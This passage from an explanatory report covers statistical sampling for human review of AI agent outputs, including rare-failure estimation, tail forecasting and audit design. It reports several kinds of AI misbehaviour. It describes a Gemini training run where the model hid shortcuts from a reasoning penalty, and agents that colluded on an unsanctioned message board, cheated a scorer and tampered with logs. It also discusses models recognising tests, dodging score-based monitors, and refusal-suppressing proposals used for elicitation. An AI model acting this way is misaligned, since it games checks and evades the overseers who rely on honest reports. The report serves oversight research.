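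An earlier method, from *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025), chooses cases one at a time and favours those where a second model's prediction differs from that of the model under test. On text-classification tasks, it lowered the squared error by a median of 32% compared with random selection, though it failed for one model on a dataset with many wrong labels. The researchers' approximate 95% intervals for the size of the error contained the actual value 88% of the time. When Liu, Liu and colleagues adapted the method to models that write free text, it did no better than random selection on any of their four benchmarks.

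The largest savings come from a method that lets evaluators stop at any time. An ordinary 95% interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. If evaluators recalculate it after every label and stop once it is narrow enough, it will miss the true value more than 5% of the time. In one simulation, the intervals from an earlier method that adapted its strata during sampling missed the true value 16% of the time.

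*CELEUS* (2026) avoids this by, in effect, betting against every possible value of the failure rate. Each bet starts with one unit and is fair if the value is correct. A fair bet has at most a 5% chance of ever growing to 20 units, so the evaluator can rule out any value whose bet reaches that level, however often they check the results. The interval of values not yet ruled out shrinks faster when the evaluator also uses scores for the unreviewed cases and favors uncertain cases for review.

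On three benchmarks, *CELEUS* needed 54% to 62% fewer labels than a standard betting method with uniform sampling. But a version that used the same interval calculation without scores or guided selection achieved much of that saving. The full method needed 18%, 37% and 30% fewer labels than this version on the three benchmarks.

Being free to stop at any time also requires more labels. *CELEUS* used at least 3,156 labels to reach an interval 5 percentage points wide. If the sample size is fixed in advance, about 1,540 random labels are enough for an ordinary interval of that width, whatever the failure rate. A company with a fixed weekly budget of 500 reviews gives up little by choosing its sample size beforehand.

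| Method | Result against a simple baseline | Result against a stricter baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Liu and colleagues, one benchmark | 16% less squared error than random selection | 8% less than equal review rates in the same strata |
| *CELEUS* | 54% to 62% fewer labels than a standard betting method | 18% to 37% fewer than its own version without scores or guided selection |
| Robust active sampling, tested by Liu, Zou and colleagues | Less error than uniform selection after the same pilot for 18 of 19 systems | Less error than the plain method with ten strata for 4 of 19 |

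Much of the disagreement about careful selection therefore comes from researchers comparing it with different baselines. Careful selection easily beats a random sample that ignores the scores, but a stratified sample is much harder to beat and takes hardly more work than a random one.

Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) use a particularly weak baseline in *Pro-Active Inference*. They select each case independently with equal probability and divide by the expected number of reviews rather than the actual number, so random variation in the sample size adds to the error. If half of all cases are positive, this doubles the variance compared with an ordinary random sample of fixed size.

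Wu and colleagues' own method updates a predictive model after every label and uses it to choose the next case. It beat uniform sampling on five of seven datasets, but beat PPI with uniform selection on only four. On the other three, updating the model with a new label tended to make its predictions worse. When they stopped updating the model, the method beat PPI on all three.

An eighth dataset was excluded because the intervals were too unreliable. It contained 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. At the smallest budget, about 3,600 labels, the method's 95% intervals contained the true rate 64.6% of the time, compared with 92.1% for uniform sampling. The predictive model had given 39 of the frauds a probability below 1%, so the method seldom selected them. A sample without them could make the estimate too low and the interval too narrow. Of the datasets in these studies,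 this one is the most similar to the running example.

### Catching and measuring with one sample

These experiments measure the quality of the estimate or ranking a sample produces, not how many bad cases reviewers catch. A company can both catch bad cases and get a sound estimate by reviewing all of its highest-scoring cases and a random sample of the rest. The cases it is certain to review add no sampling error, because each represents only itself.

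Suppose that scores also separate the cases within the high-score stratum of the running example, so that half of the top 250 are bad and 10% of the other 750 are. The stratum still contains 200 bad cases. If the company reviews the highest-scoring cases first and divides its remaining reviews by Neyman's formula, the results are:

| Highest-scoring cases reviewed with certainty | Random reviews of the rest | Bad cases found | Standard error (percentage points) |
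|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 13 | 0.20 |
| 250 | 250 | 128 | 0.27 |
| 400 | 100 | 141 | 0.43 |
| 500 | 0 | 150 | No estimate for all cases |

If staff split their reviews evenly between targeting bad cases and measuring the failure rate, they catch 85% of the bad cases they would catch by targeting alone. They also measure the failure rate more precisely than with a simple random sample of 500, which has a standard error of 0.31 points. Shifting another 150 reviews to targeting would find only 13 more bad cases and increase the standard error by more than half.

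The two aims conflict less than they seem to because the top 250 cases are a tiny part of the total. They contain many of the bad cases, but nearly all the uncertainty about the failure rate comes from the two larger strata. The result depends on how well the highest scores identify bad cases. If the top 250 were no more likely to be bad than the rest of the high-score stratum, staff would find about 55 bad cases instead of 128.

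### When the savings are large

An uneven split often saves less than the differences between cases suggest, because the best number of reviews for each case is proportional to the square root of its variance. Suppose a company wants to measure the failure rates of two agents, and one agent's labels have four times the variance of the other's. The best split gives that agent twice as many reviews, but this saves only 10% of the reviews compared with an equal split.

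Uneven stakes can raise or lower the saving. If errors about the harder agent also matter four times as much, it should get four times as many reviews as the easier one, and the saving rises to 26%. If errors about the easier agent matter four times as much, the two differences cancel out and an equal split is best.

*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* tests a policy for dividing reviews among many such tasks when nobody knows their difficulty in advance. For each task, the policy estimates how much the labels vary after an AI-based correction and adds an allowance for uncertainty, so it doesn't neglect a task whose first few labels made it look easy. It then assigns the next review to the task where that review should reduce the weighted error most relative to the review's cost.

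The policy needed up to 22.7% fewer labels than an equal split in simulations, but at most 4.5% fewer on a real survey with 68 questions. The hardest survey question had about ten times the variance of the easiest, but most questions had more similar variances, so even a policy given every question's difficulty from the start could have saved only about a tenth of the labels. In problems constructed so that difficulty, importance and cost all varied, the policy's error was up to 40% lower than with an equal split.

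The running example is unusually promising by this standard. If the scores are as good as the example assumes, the standard deviation of a label is almost 13 times as large in the high-score stratum as in the low-score one.

Evidence is mixed on whether careful selection helps more when the budget is small. Liu, Liu and colleagues report the largest gains at small budgets, but their results vary too irregularly with the budget to show a clear trend. In Liu, Zou and colleagues' HelpSteer3 experiment, the gain from a score-based split fell from 7.1% to 2.6% when the budget shrank from 25% of cases to 5%. Each label matters more when the budget is small, but there are also fewer labels from which to learn a good split.

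A company that reviews outputs every week can avoid much of this difficulty by using labels from earlier weeks, instead of a separate pilot, to choose this week's split. Because the company fixes the split before seeing any new labels, the estimate stays unbiased even if the agents' behaviour has changed, although it may then be less precise.

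## Can sampling find failures that are rare and serious?

Halving the number of reviews needed helps a company measure a failure rate of 0.47%, but it does little to help find failures that occur once in 100,000 cases. Such a failure happens about once a week in the running example, and it would happen 500 to 1,000 times a week at Anthropic's weekly volume of roughly 50 to 100 million transcripts. As *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, events that developers have almost no chance of seeing in testing can be common after release.

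### The rule of three

If a share *r* of cases is bad, the chance that *n* random reviews find none of them is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate, *u*, is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. *The Invisible Leash* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning, derives an exact limit and a simple bound on it, which at 95% confidence are

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≤ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If staff find nothing bad in 500 random transcripts, the 95% upper limit on the rate of bad transcripts is about 3/500, or 0.6%, by the rule of three. The week's 100,000 transcripts could still include about 600 bad ones.

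| Upper limit | Clean reviews needed | Time at 500 reviews a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 500 | 1 week |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 14 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 11.5 years |

A single failure among the 300,000 would raise the number needed to about 474,000. The limits also assume that reviewers catch every bad case. If they catch only 70%, 500 reviews that find no failures give a limit of 0.85%.

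The chance of catching a rare failure is just as poor. If 10 of the 100,000 transcripts are bad, reviewing 500 at random has about a 5% chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰) of finding at least one. Over a year the chance rises to 93%, but by then the agents will have failed about 520 times. Staff would need to read about 26,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten in the same week.

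Neyman allocation does not help much either. It assigns 316 reviews to the low-score stratum, and if none of them turns up a bad case, that stratum could still contain about 850.

An AI judge could read 300,000 transcripts. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would flag about 300 good ones, few enough for people to check in a week. But the resulting limit on the failure rate would cover only failures that the judge recognises.

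OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI takes recent conversations, replaces the old model's last response with one from the model it plans to release, and grades the results automatically. It analysed about 1.3 million conversations this way. Its predictions of how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour would occur had a median error of a factor of 1.5, but OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI therefore still uses red-teaming and other targeted tests for rare, severe risks.

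### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws more often where failures are likely and then reweights the results, as the Horvitz–Thompson weights described earlier do for a fixed set of cases.

Suppose that 10 of the 100,000 transcripts are bad and that a detector flags 1,000 as suspicious. Staff review a random 400 of the flagged transcripts and a random 100 of the other 99,000. In the estimate of the total number of bad transcripts, each one found in the flagged group counts as 2.5 and each one found in the rest counts as 990.

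| Sample | Location of the ten bad cases | Bad cases found on average | Standard error of the estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | Anywhere | 0.05 | 45 |
| 400 suspicious, 100 others | All in the suspicious group | 4 | 4 |
| 400 suspicious, 100 others | Nine in the suspicious group, one elsewhere | 3.6 | 32 |

If the detector catches all ten, a simple random sample would need about 40,000 reviews to be as precise. Missing one case removes most of this gain. In 989 weeks out of 990, the sample leaves out the missed case and the estimate averages 9. In the remaining week, the estimate is about 1,000. The missed case accounts for nearly all the variance because its selection probability is tiny, yet in most weeks the staff would report a standard error of about 4.

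### Drawing outputs from a less safe model

A developer can also draw new outputs from a model whenever it likes. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful response to a particular query. They sample responses from a less safe version of the model, called the proposal, and weight each harmful one by

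p(response) / q(response),

where *p* is its probability under the real model and *q* its probability under the proposal. The average weight, counting harmless responses as zero, is an unbiased estimate.

Suppose the real model responds harmfully once in 10,000 times and the proposal does so half the time. If every harmful response has the same weight, that weight is 0.0001/0.5, or 1/5,000. With 500 samples from the proposal, the standard error is about 4% of the true rate, whereas with 500 samples from the real model, there is a 95% chance of seeing no harmful response.

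Angell and colleagues build the proposal by adding a vector to the model's internal activations that makes the model less likely to refuse. They also mix in the original model's predictions, so that the proposal can produce anything the original model can. They then choose the settings that should give the most precise estimates.

In tests, 500 to 1,000 samples gave roughly the same estimates as 10,000 samples from the real model. The method needs access to the model's weights, and the tests covered only small models, single-turn conversations and an AI judge of harm. The 10,000-sample estimates also become unreliable for the rarest failures, since 10,000 samples with no failures rule out only rates above 3 in 10,000. Some of the method's estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, too low to check by direct sampling. If the real model fails in a way that the proposal almost never does, the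 estimate will usually be too low, as with the missed transcript.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blend a less safe model's predictions with the real model's in varying proportions. They measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, then extrapolate to estimate the real model's compliance rate. This assumes that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls in a straight line as the blend approaches the real model. The line fitted well in their tests, but they warn that it may not elsewhere.

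They took requests that Qwen 3 4B refused 100 times in a row and tried to identify which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries. Their method did as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses, and better than importance sampling. But they measured how well it separated the two groups of requests, not how accurate the estimated rates were. Their version of importance sampling also lacked the tuned proposal that Angell and colleagues used. ARC's earlier *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* found that importance sampling did better than extrapolating from a model's internal activations, though only at predicting a single token.

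### Reaching rare inputs in stages

The methods above hold the query fixed, but a failure can also be rare because few inputs cause it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) learns which inputs tend to cause errors and uses this to apply importance sampling to benchmark questions. Among models that were all more than 99.9% accurate, the estimated failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

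In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) sample the rare, worst responses in stages. Suppose a tester draws random prompts and keeps the 10% that produce the worst responses. The tester then generates variations on those prompts whose responses are at least as bad, keeps the worst 10% again, and repeats. Each round is easy to sample, and after five rounds the remaining prompts represent 0.1⁵ of the original distribution, or 1 in 100,000.

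This works only if severity comes in degrees. Eshra and colleagues measured responses that were far too long or repetitive, where sampling can move from a slightly long answer to a longer one. For a prompt that makes a model plant a vulnerability, there may be no similar prompts that cause milder failures to start from. Eshra and colleagues also used artificial strings of tokens as prompts, and they say their probabilities are for comparing models, not for estimating how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

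### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate risks at a scale much larger than the test. They start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to that query shows the behaviour. This probability can be small but above zero even if the query never produces the behaviour during testing, so a test with no failures still contains information about risk.

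Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. It is roughly the highest that a developer should expect among *n* queries. Jones and colleagues transform each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log p), and assume that among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. This is equivalent to assuming that

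−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where *C* and *k* are constants. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. Multiplying the number of queries by ten has reduced the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%.

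The forecast is sensitive to measurement errors. If the second figure were 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 1.7% to 0.03%.

To study misuse, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude without safety training write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because this takes little computation. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

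The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% for forecasts about 90,000 queries based on 900. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a lognormal distribution to all the queries. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by a factor of thousands. Many of these errors were in forecasts of tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

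Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, in cases where no query in the test had exceeded it. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven, compared with a factor of thousands for the lognormal method. In a smaller experiment, they sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. In 75% of cases, their method correctly predicted whether any query would produce them more than half the time.

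In another experiment, on misaligned actions, the team varied the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Estimates of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, or 14 when no probability in the test had exceeded 50%.

The forecasts can also help a red-teamer decide which model to spend a budget on, though the choice is still often wrong. In this test, the red-teamer wants the query with the highest elicitation probability and can buy many queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku or a tenth to a hundredth as many from the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The red-teamer tries 100 to 1,000 queries from each model, then uses the forecasts to choose between them. Across 223 settings, this choice was right 63% of the time, against 54% for always choosing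 the model that was usually better. When the true results differed by more than a factor of 100, it was right 79% of the time.

### What the tail forecast assumes

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) states the main assumption, that the line stays straight out to the scale of deployment. The line would bend if the scores had a normal, lognormal or Pareto distribution, or an upper bound. In the example above, a normal distribution through the same two points would forecast 0.7% for 100,000 queries instead of 1.7%, and ten data points are too few to show which is right.

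The error can be larger if a rare failure has a different cause from the mild ones. Suppose one query in a million contains an unusual file format that makes an agent delete its logs. A line fitted to a thousand ordinary queries would be the same whether or not this problem existed.

The method also assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, but real queries change as attackers adapt and users find new uses. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for query volumes at most about a thousand times larger than their test sets. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries but did not test this.

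Angell and colleagues partly followed this up. They replaced the single harmful answer with their estimate of the probability of any harmful response, and predicted the worst query in a held-back set. The predictions were reliable, but the held-back set was only a little more than twice as large as the test set, and both contained rewordings of the same 309 queries. Forecasting for a thousand times as many new queries is much harder.

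Pernice and Aranguri suggest that the pattern Jones and colleagues found may depend more on how harmfulness varies among the prompts in a dataset than on how a model's responses vary in one situation. If so, a developer would need to fit a new line whenever the mix of queries changed.

### Transluce's propensity bound

Transluce trains AI investigators to write prompts that elicit a chosen behaviour. When the behaviour is rare, nearly every prompt fails, so an investigator gets almost no feedback about which prompts came closest. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann describes Transluce's solution, the propensity bound, which is a lower limit on how strongly a prompt elicits the behaviour.

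The investigator writes a prompt, and a separate proposal model that shows the behaviour more readily writes the response. A judge scores how well the response fits the description of the behaviour. According to *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026), the reward combines this score with a correction for how likely the response is under the target model relative to the proposal model. The reward can therefore rise before the target model has shown the behaviour.

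For a yes-or-no behaviour, and a proposal that only writes responses showing it, the bound is

log P(behaviour) ≥ average of log(p/q),

where *p* and *q* are again the probabilities of a response under the target and the proposal. Importance sampling averages the ratios themselves, which gives the exact probability. The bound averages their logarithms, and the average of the logarithms can never exceed the logarithm of the average.

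Suppose the proposal generates two harmful responses equally often, and the target generates one of them once in 1,000 times and the other once in 100,000. The ratios of the target's probability to the proposal's are 0.002 and 0.00002. Their ordinary average is 0.00101, the target's true probability of responding harmfully. Averaging their logarithms and then exponentiating gives a lower bound of 0.0002, about a fifth of the true value. The bound would equal the true value if the proposal generated the two responses in the same proportions as the target.

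The bound makes no assumption about the shape of the tail. If the judge is right, a high value is evidence that the target will misbehave on that prompt. A low value doesn't establish that the target is safe, because the proposal may generate responses unlike the target's own failures. According to Transluce's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the method found ordinary-seeming prompts that led open-weight models to encourage self-harm.

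### Why finding a failure does not give its frequency

The propensity bound applies to a given prompt. How often a failure occurs in real use also depends on how often people write prompts like it:

frequency in use = sum over all prompts of (share of use × probability of failure on that prompt).

A search that favours prompts likely to cause failures doesn't show how often users send such prompts. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) catalogue more than 1,300 patterns of odd or harmful behaviour that Transluce found by automated search. They sampled many responses for each pattern to estimate how often the behaviour occurs, and the rates ranged from 1% to nearly 100%. If a model fails in half of the conversations that fit a pattern, the pattern accounts for one failure in 2,000 conversations when one conversation in 1,000 fits it, but one in 20 million when only one in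 10 million does. Schwettmann acknowledges that Transluce must separately measure how common such conversations are.

Jones and colleagues add that optimised searches can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss real ones by searching in the wrong place. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first problem by searching for categories of query instead of exact wordings, because real users are more likely to write something that fits a category than to use a particular wording.

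A company can then search its own records for the category. If 200 of the week's 100,000 transcripts fit, staff can read all of them and count the failures, which gives the frequency for that category only.

### When one example is enough

A company may not need to know how often a catastrophic failure occurs before acting on it. If an agent had tried even once to disable its own monitoring, developers would fix it without waiting for a failure rate. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes failures that researchers provoked in AI agents as "early warning signs" that developers should measure and mitigate before giving agents more authority.

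A value-of-information calculation supports this reply. Suppose a fix costs $1 million, each failure would cost $10 billion, and the agents produce 5.2 million transcripts a year. Over one year, the fix is worthwhile if the failure occurs more than about once in 50 billion transcripts. Almost no plausible estimate of the failure rate would change the decision to make the fix, so estimating the rate has little value for that decision.

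The reply is weaker when the fix has serious drawbacks, such as delaying a release or refusing many harmless requests, or when there are many failures to fix. A developer with 1,300 patterns to fix needs to know which ones users are likely to encounter.

Frequency also matters when checking whether a fix worked. Angell and colleagues reworded harmful queries without trying to make them more effective, and the probability of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one query to Microsoft's Phi-4, the probability rose from 5 in a trillion to 0.15%. A developer who retrained a model and tested only the original wording could conclude that the failure was gone when other wordings still commonly caused it.

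Most importantly, the reply applies only after someone has found an example. One failure proves a problem exists, but a search that finds nothing doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate unless the developer knows how often the search would have found such a failure. Developers can measure this by planting failures and counting how many the search finds, but the result applies only to accidental failures that resemble the planted ones, not to failures that a model hides on purpose.

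## What happens when the model responds to the selection rule?

With random samples, tail forecasts and planted failures, people draw conclusions about cases nobody has read from cases they have read. This works if the model would have produced the same outputs under any other selection rule, but a strategic model would change its outputs depending on the rule. A rule that would have worked on last month's outputs can therefore fail once the company adopts it.

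A model can respond in this way without planning to. If training rewards a model for outputs that an automatic monitor classifies as harmless, the training encourages both good behaviour and any misbehaviour that the monitor misses.

### Which assumption each failure breaks

| What happens | Assumption that fails | What it damages most |
|---|---|---|
| The model behaves well when it expects review | Reviewed cases resemble unreviewed ones | Tests before release |
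| Failures move to where scores are low | Cases with higher scores are more likely to be bad | Ranking by score |
| Harmless but puzzling cases absorb the budget | A label that is hard to predict is worth having | Expected information gain (EIG) |
| The output misleads the reviewer | Labels are correct | Every selection rule |
| The scoring model shares the model's blind spot | The scoring model can recognise the model's failures | Ranking by score |
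| Past labels stop describing present behaviour | Each stratum's rate of bad cases is stable | Neyman allocation and any rule that uses a prior |

A model can reserve good behaviour for reviewed cases only if it can predict, when it acts, which cases will be reviewed. If a company draws 500 transcripts at random at the end of the week, the model has no information about which ones will be drawn. But if a transcript's chance of selection depends on a score the model can predict, the model may be able to estimate that chance. In a test before release, people may read every output, and the model may be able to detect the test from its setting.

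A shared blind spot can arise by accident. In the self-assessment system described earlier, Claude rates its own conversations. If it doesn't recognise a certain kind of answer as harmful, it is more likely to give that answer and then to score it as safe. Reviewers who work down a ranking of these scores will seldom see such answers. They can still estimate how common the answers are from a random sample if they recognise the harm that the model missed, because prediction-powered inference subtracts the score's average error, whatever its cause.

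### When the bad cases move

If a company believes that 0.1% of low-score cases are bad, a label there has an entropy of 0.0114 bits, which is the upper limit on its expected information gain (EIG). The EIG is usually far lower. If the company holds that belief as firmly as it would after seeing about 1,000 labels, the EIG is only 0.0006 bits. Both the limit and the EIG depend on the company's belief, not on the true share of bad cases. If hundreds of bad cases move into the low-score group, the calculated EIG stays the same until reviewers find some of them.

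A puzzling transcript can have a much higher EIG. In the earlier example of transcripts with unexplained gaps, one label had an EIG of 0.71 bits. That is more than 60 times the limit for a low-score label, so a company that chooses transcripts by EIG would review the puzzling one first, even if the gap turned out to be harmless.

The selection rule does not spend many labels on a single puzzle. After two labels that point to the same explanation, the expected information gain (EIG) of a third is only 0.01 bits. Puzzling cases can use up the whole review budget only if they keep raising new questions. The selection also depends on which unknown the labels are meant to resolve, since EIG about the overall failure rate still favours the low-score stratum.

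Now suppose all 470 bad cases in the running example move to the low-score stratum, where they make up 0.52% of the 90,000 cases. The company doesn't know this and keeps using its old selection rule.

| How the company uses 500 reviews | Reviews of low-score cases | Chance of finding at least one bad case |
|---|---|---|
| The 500 highest scores | 0 | 0% |
| Half in the high-score stratum, the rest by Neyman's formula | 173 | 60% |
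| The old Neyman allocation | 316 | 81% |
| A uniform random sample | About 450 | About 90% |

Staff who read only the highest-scoring outputs would go from finding about 100 bad cases a week to finding none, which could look like an improvement. With the old Neyman allocation, staff would find fewer than two bad cases a week on average, but the estimated failure rate would still be right on average. Its standard error would rise from 0.20 to 0.36 percentage points, which is worse than the 0.31 from a uniform sample. Setting selection probabilities by score improves precision only while the scores predict which outputs are bad.

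The company could use the new labels to update its allocation, but the update would be based on last week's behaviour. If the model changed where it fails again, the company would again be using the wrong rates.

### Do models respond to observation or scoring?

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, studied whether models can tell a test from real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, they tested GPT-5 and three Claude models, all from 2025. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company, while another AI played the user and made up the results of the model's actions. The researchers built the setting to resemble Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used records of their own institute's work with Claude Code for comparison.

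The researchers showed each Claude model pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asked which was the test. When both came from ordinary coding work, most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. The models were much better at recognising tests that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research. They often explained that these tasks were more sensitive than the everyday work in the other transcripts.

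Some models also said, unprompted, that they might be in a test. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3%, respectively. Models that mentioned a test did not necessarily believe they were in one, since they often went on to treat the situation as real.

Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models. An AI grader flagged a few attempts, but the researchers read a sample and judged all of those to be false alarms. They acknowledge that their tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is very confident that nobody will catch it. The result is therefore weakest for models that would respond to a selection rule. The study also tested older models, and the researchers expect more capable ones to recognise tests more easily.

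The study measures whether models can recognise a test, which they must do before they can behave differently in one. It doesn't measure whether they would behave differently, or whether they can predict which of their real outputs people will review. If a model is suspicious because a task is sensitive, it will probably be just as suspicious when the same task comes up outside the test, so its test behaviour could still be a fair guide to its behaviour in real use.

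Google has reported a clear case of a model responding to how it was scored, though this happened during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while language about shortcuts in its reasoning became 61% less frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

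If shortcuts became 26% more common, as the signs in the solutions suggest, then unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

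The run shows that a score can become less informative when training penalises what the score detects. A company that wants to use written reasoning to select cases for review should therefore avoid training against that reasoning, although it then gives up a direct way to discourage the misbehaviour it sees there. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. It also does not show that a model foresaw a review and planned around it.

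Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro can do this better than any current model, but nobody knew that at its release because the benchmark that measures this ability did not yet exist.

Agents in the Hugging Face incident went further by trying to learn how a scoring system worked. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them, rather than stealing the answers. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, sometimes by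 tampering with logs.

This is the most direct evidence that agents may study a scoring rule and adapt to it. However, the scorer measured success at hacking tasks and did not choose cases for human review. An agent that wants a high grade has a reason to study the grader, but it may have no reason to study a safety monitor that doesn't affect its grade. The investigators also inferred the agents' motive from transcripts, which they read largely with the help of AI readers they considered unreliable.

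*The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by noze, reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Choosing the right transcript to review helps little if it is a false record of what happened.

None of this evidence shows how a model's behaviour changes with the chance of human review. An experiment could test this by telling a model different review probabilities, giving it the same opportunity to misbehave each time, and measuring how often it does.

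### The random floor and its price

A random floor, which gives every transcript a minimum chance of review, is the simplest protection against failures that shift to low-scoring transcripts. Suppose the company reads the 400 highest-scoring transcripts and draws the other 100 at random from the remaining 99,600. Each of those 99,600 has about a 0.1% chance of review, and the model cannot reduce that chance by lowering a transcript's score.

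If all 470 bad cases move to the low-score stratum, the 100 random reviews have a 38% chance of finding at least one in a given week and an 85% chance over four weeks. If the bad cases stay where they were, the company catches about 20 fewer of them a week with the floor than without it, because one in five of the high-score reviews it gives up would have found a bad case.

The floor is much less useful against a few serious failures. If only ten bad cases were hidden among the low scores, it would have about a 1% chance of finding one each week. It also deters little by itself, because under the inspection-game condition a 0.1% chance of review deters misbehaviour only if the penalty is more than 1,000 times the gain.

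In *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026) give a theoretical reason to keep every selection probability above zero. They study predictive models that learn from selected data and are misspecified, meaning that no version of the model can describe the truth exactly. A monitor trained on reviewers' labels could be misspecified.

Tang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the model's average squared error across ordinary cases. The bound is proportional to the largest value, over all cases, of

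(probability of the case in ordinary use) / (probability of the case in the training data).

For a uniform sample, this ratio is 1 everywhere. In the example with 100 random reviews, its largest value is about 5, because the low-score cases get about a fifth of the reviews they would get in a uniform sample. If the company reviews only the highest-scoring cases, the ratio has no upper limit, so the bound guarantees nothing.

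The actual error may be far below the bound, so a company cannot use the result to decide how large its floor should be. The result also assumes that the relationship between a case and its label is the same in training and in use, which may not hold if the model under review changes its behaviour.

### Keeping the draw secret

In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulate a regulated company that reports a figure between 0 and 1 in each of 12 rounds, and an auditor that checks the figure in some rounds. The auditor's policy for choosing rounds is public, and they test how much it matters that the actual draw is kept secret. The setting is based on European rules for online platforms and AI systems.

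If *m* is the reported figure and *n* the number of cases behind it, the auditor flags a report that differs from the truth by more than

1.96 × √(m(1 − m)/n).

One simulated company always reports a figure that is 0.05 too high. An auditor who checks every third round catches it at the first check. Another company knows which rounds the auditor will check and exaggerates by 0.05 only in the others. None of the five audit policies in the benchmark catches this second company. One of those policies picks four rounds at random, but this doesn't help because it reveals them in advance.

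When the auditor keeps the four random rounds secret, it catches, in all 30 runs, both strategies that Burnat and Davidson tried. A company that exaggerates in every round is always caught, because every check finds the same gap. A company that guesses which four rounds the auditor will check, and exaggerates in the other eight, escapes only if it guesses all four correctly, a one in 495 chance.

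These results depend on how often the company misreports. If it exaggerates in only one of the 12 rounds, it has a two in three chance of going undetected. Secret checks are therefore much better at catching persistent misbehaviour than at catching a single attempt.

Another simulated company avoids detection by basing its figure on fewer cases. When a figure of 0.5 is based on 1,000 cases, the auditor flags any gap above 0.031. With 100 cases, the limit rises to 0.098, so an exaggeration of 0.05 passes. Checking more rounds does not help, because the report passes every check. A minimum sample size catches this company at the first check but would also flag honest companies with few cases to report.

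Missing records raise a similar problem for reviewers of AI agents. A company could count a transcript as failing review if too much of it is missing. This would stop agents from benefiting from gaps, but it would also cause false alarms whenever the logging software failed.

In the benchmark, the auditor always learns the true figure, and companies never change strategy after getting caught. The benchmark assigns no costs or rewards, so it can't be used to identify the best strategy for either side or predict how real companies would behave. It does show that an audit schedule can work well against one kind of misreporting and fail completely against another.

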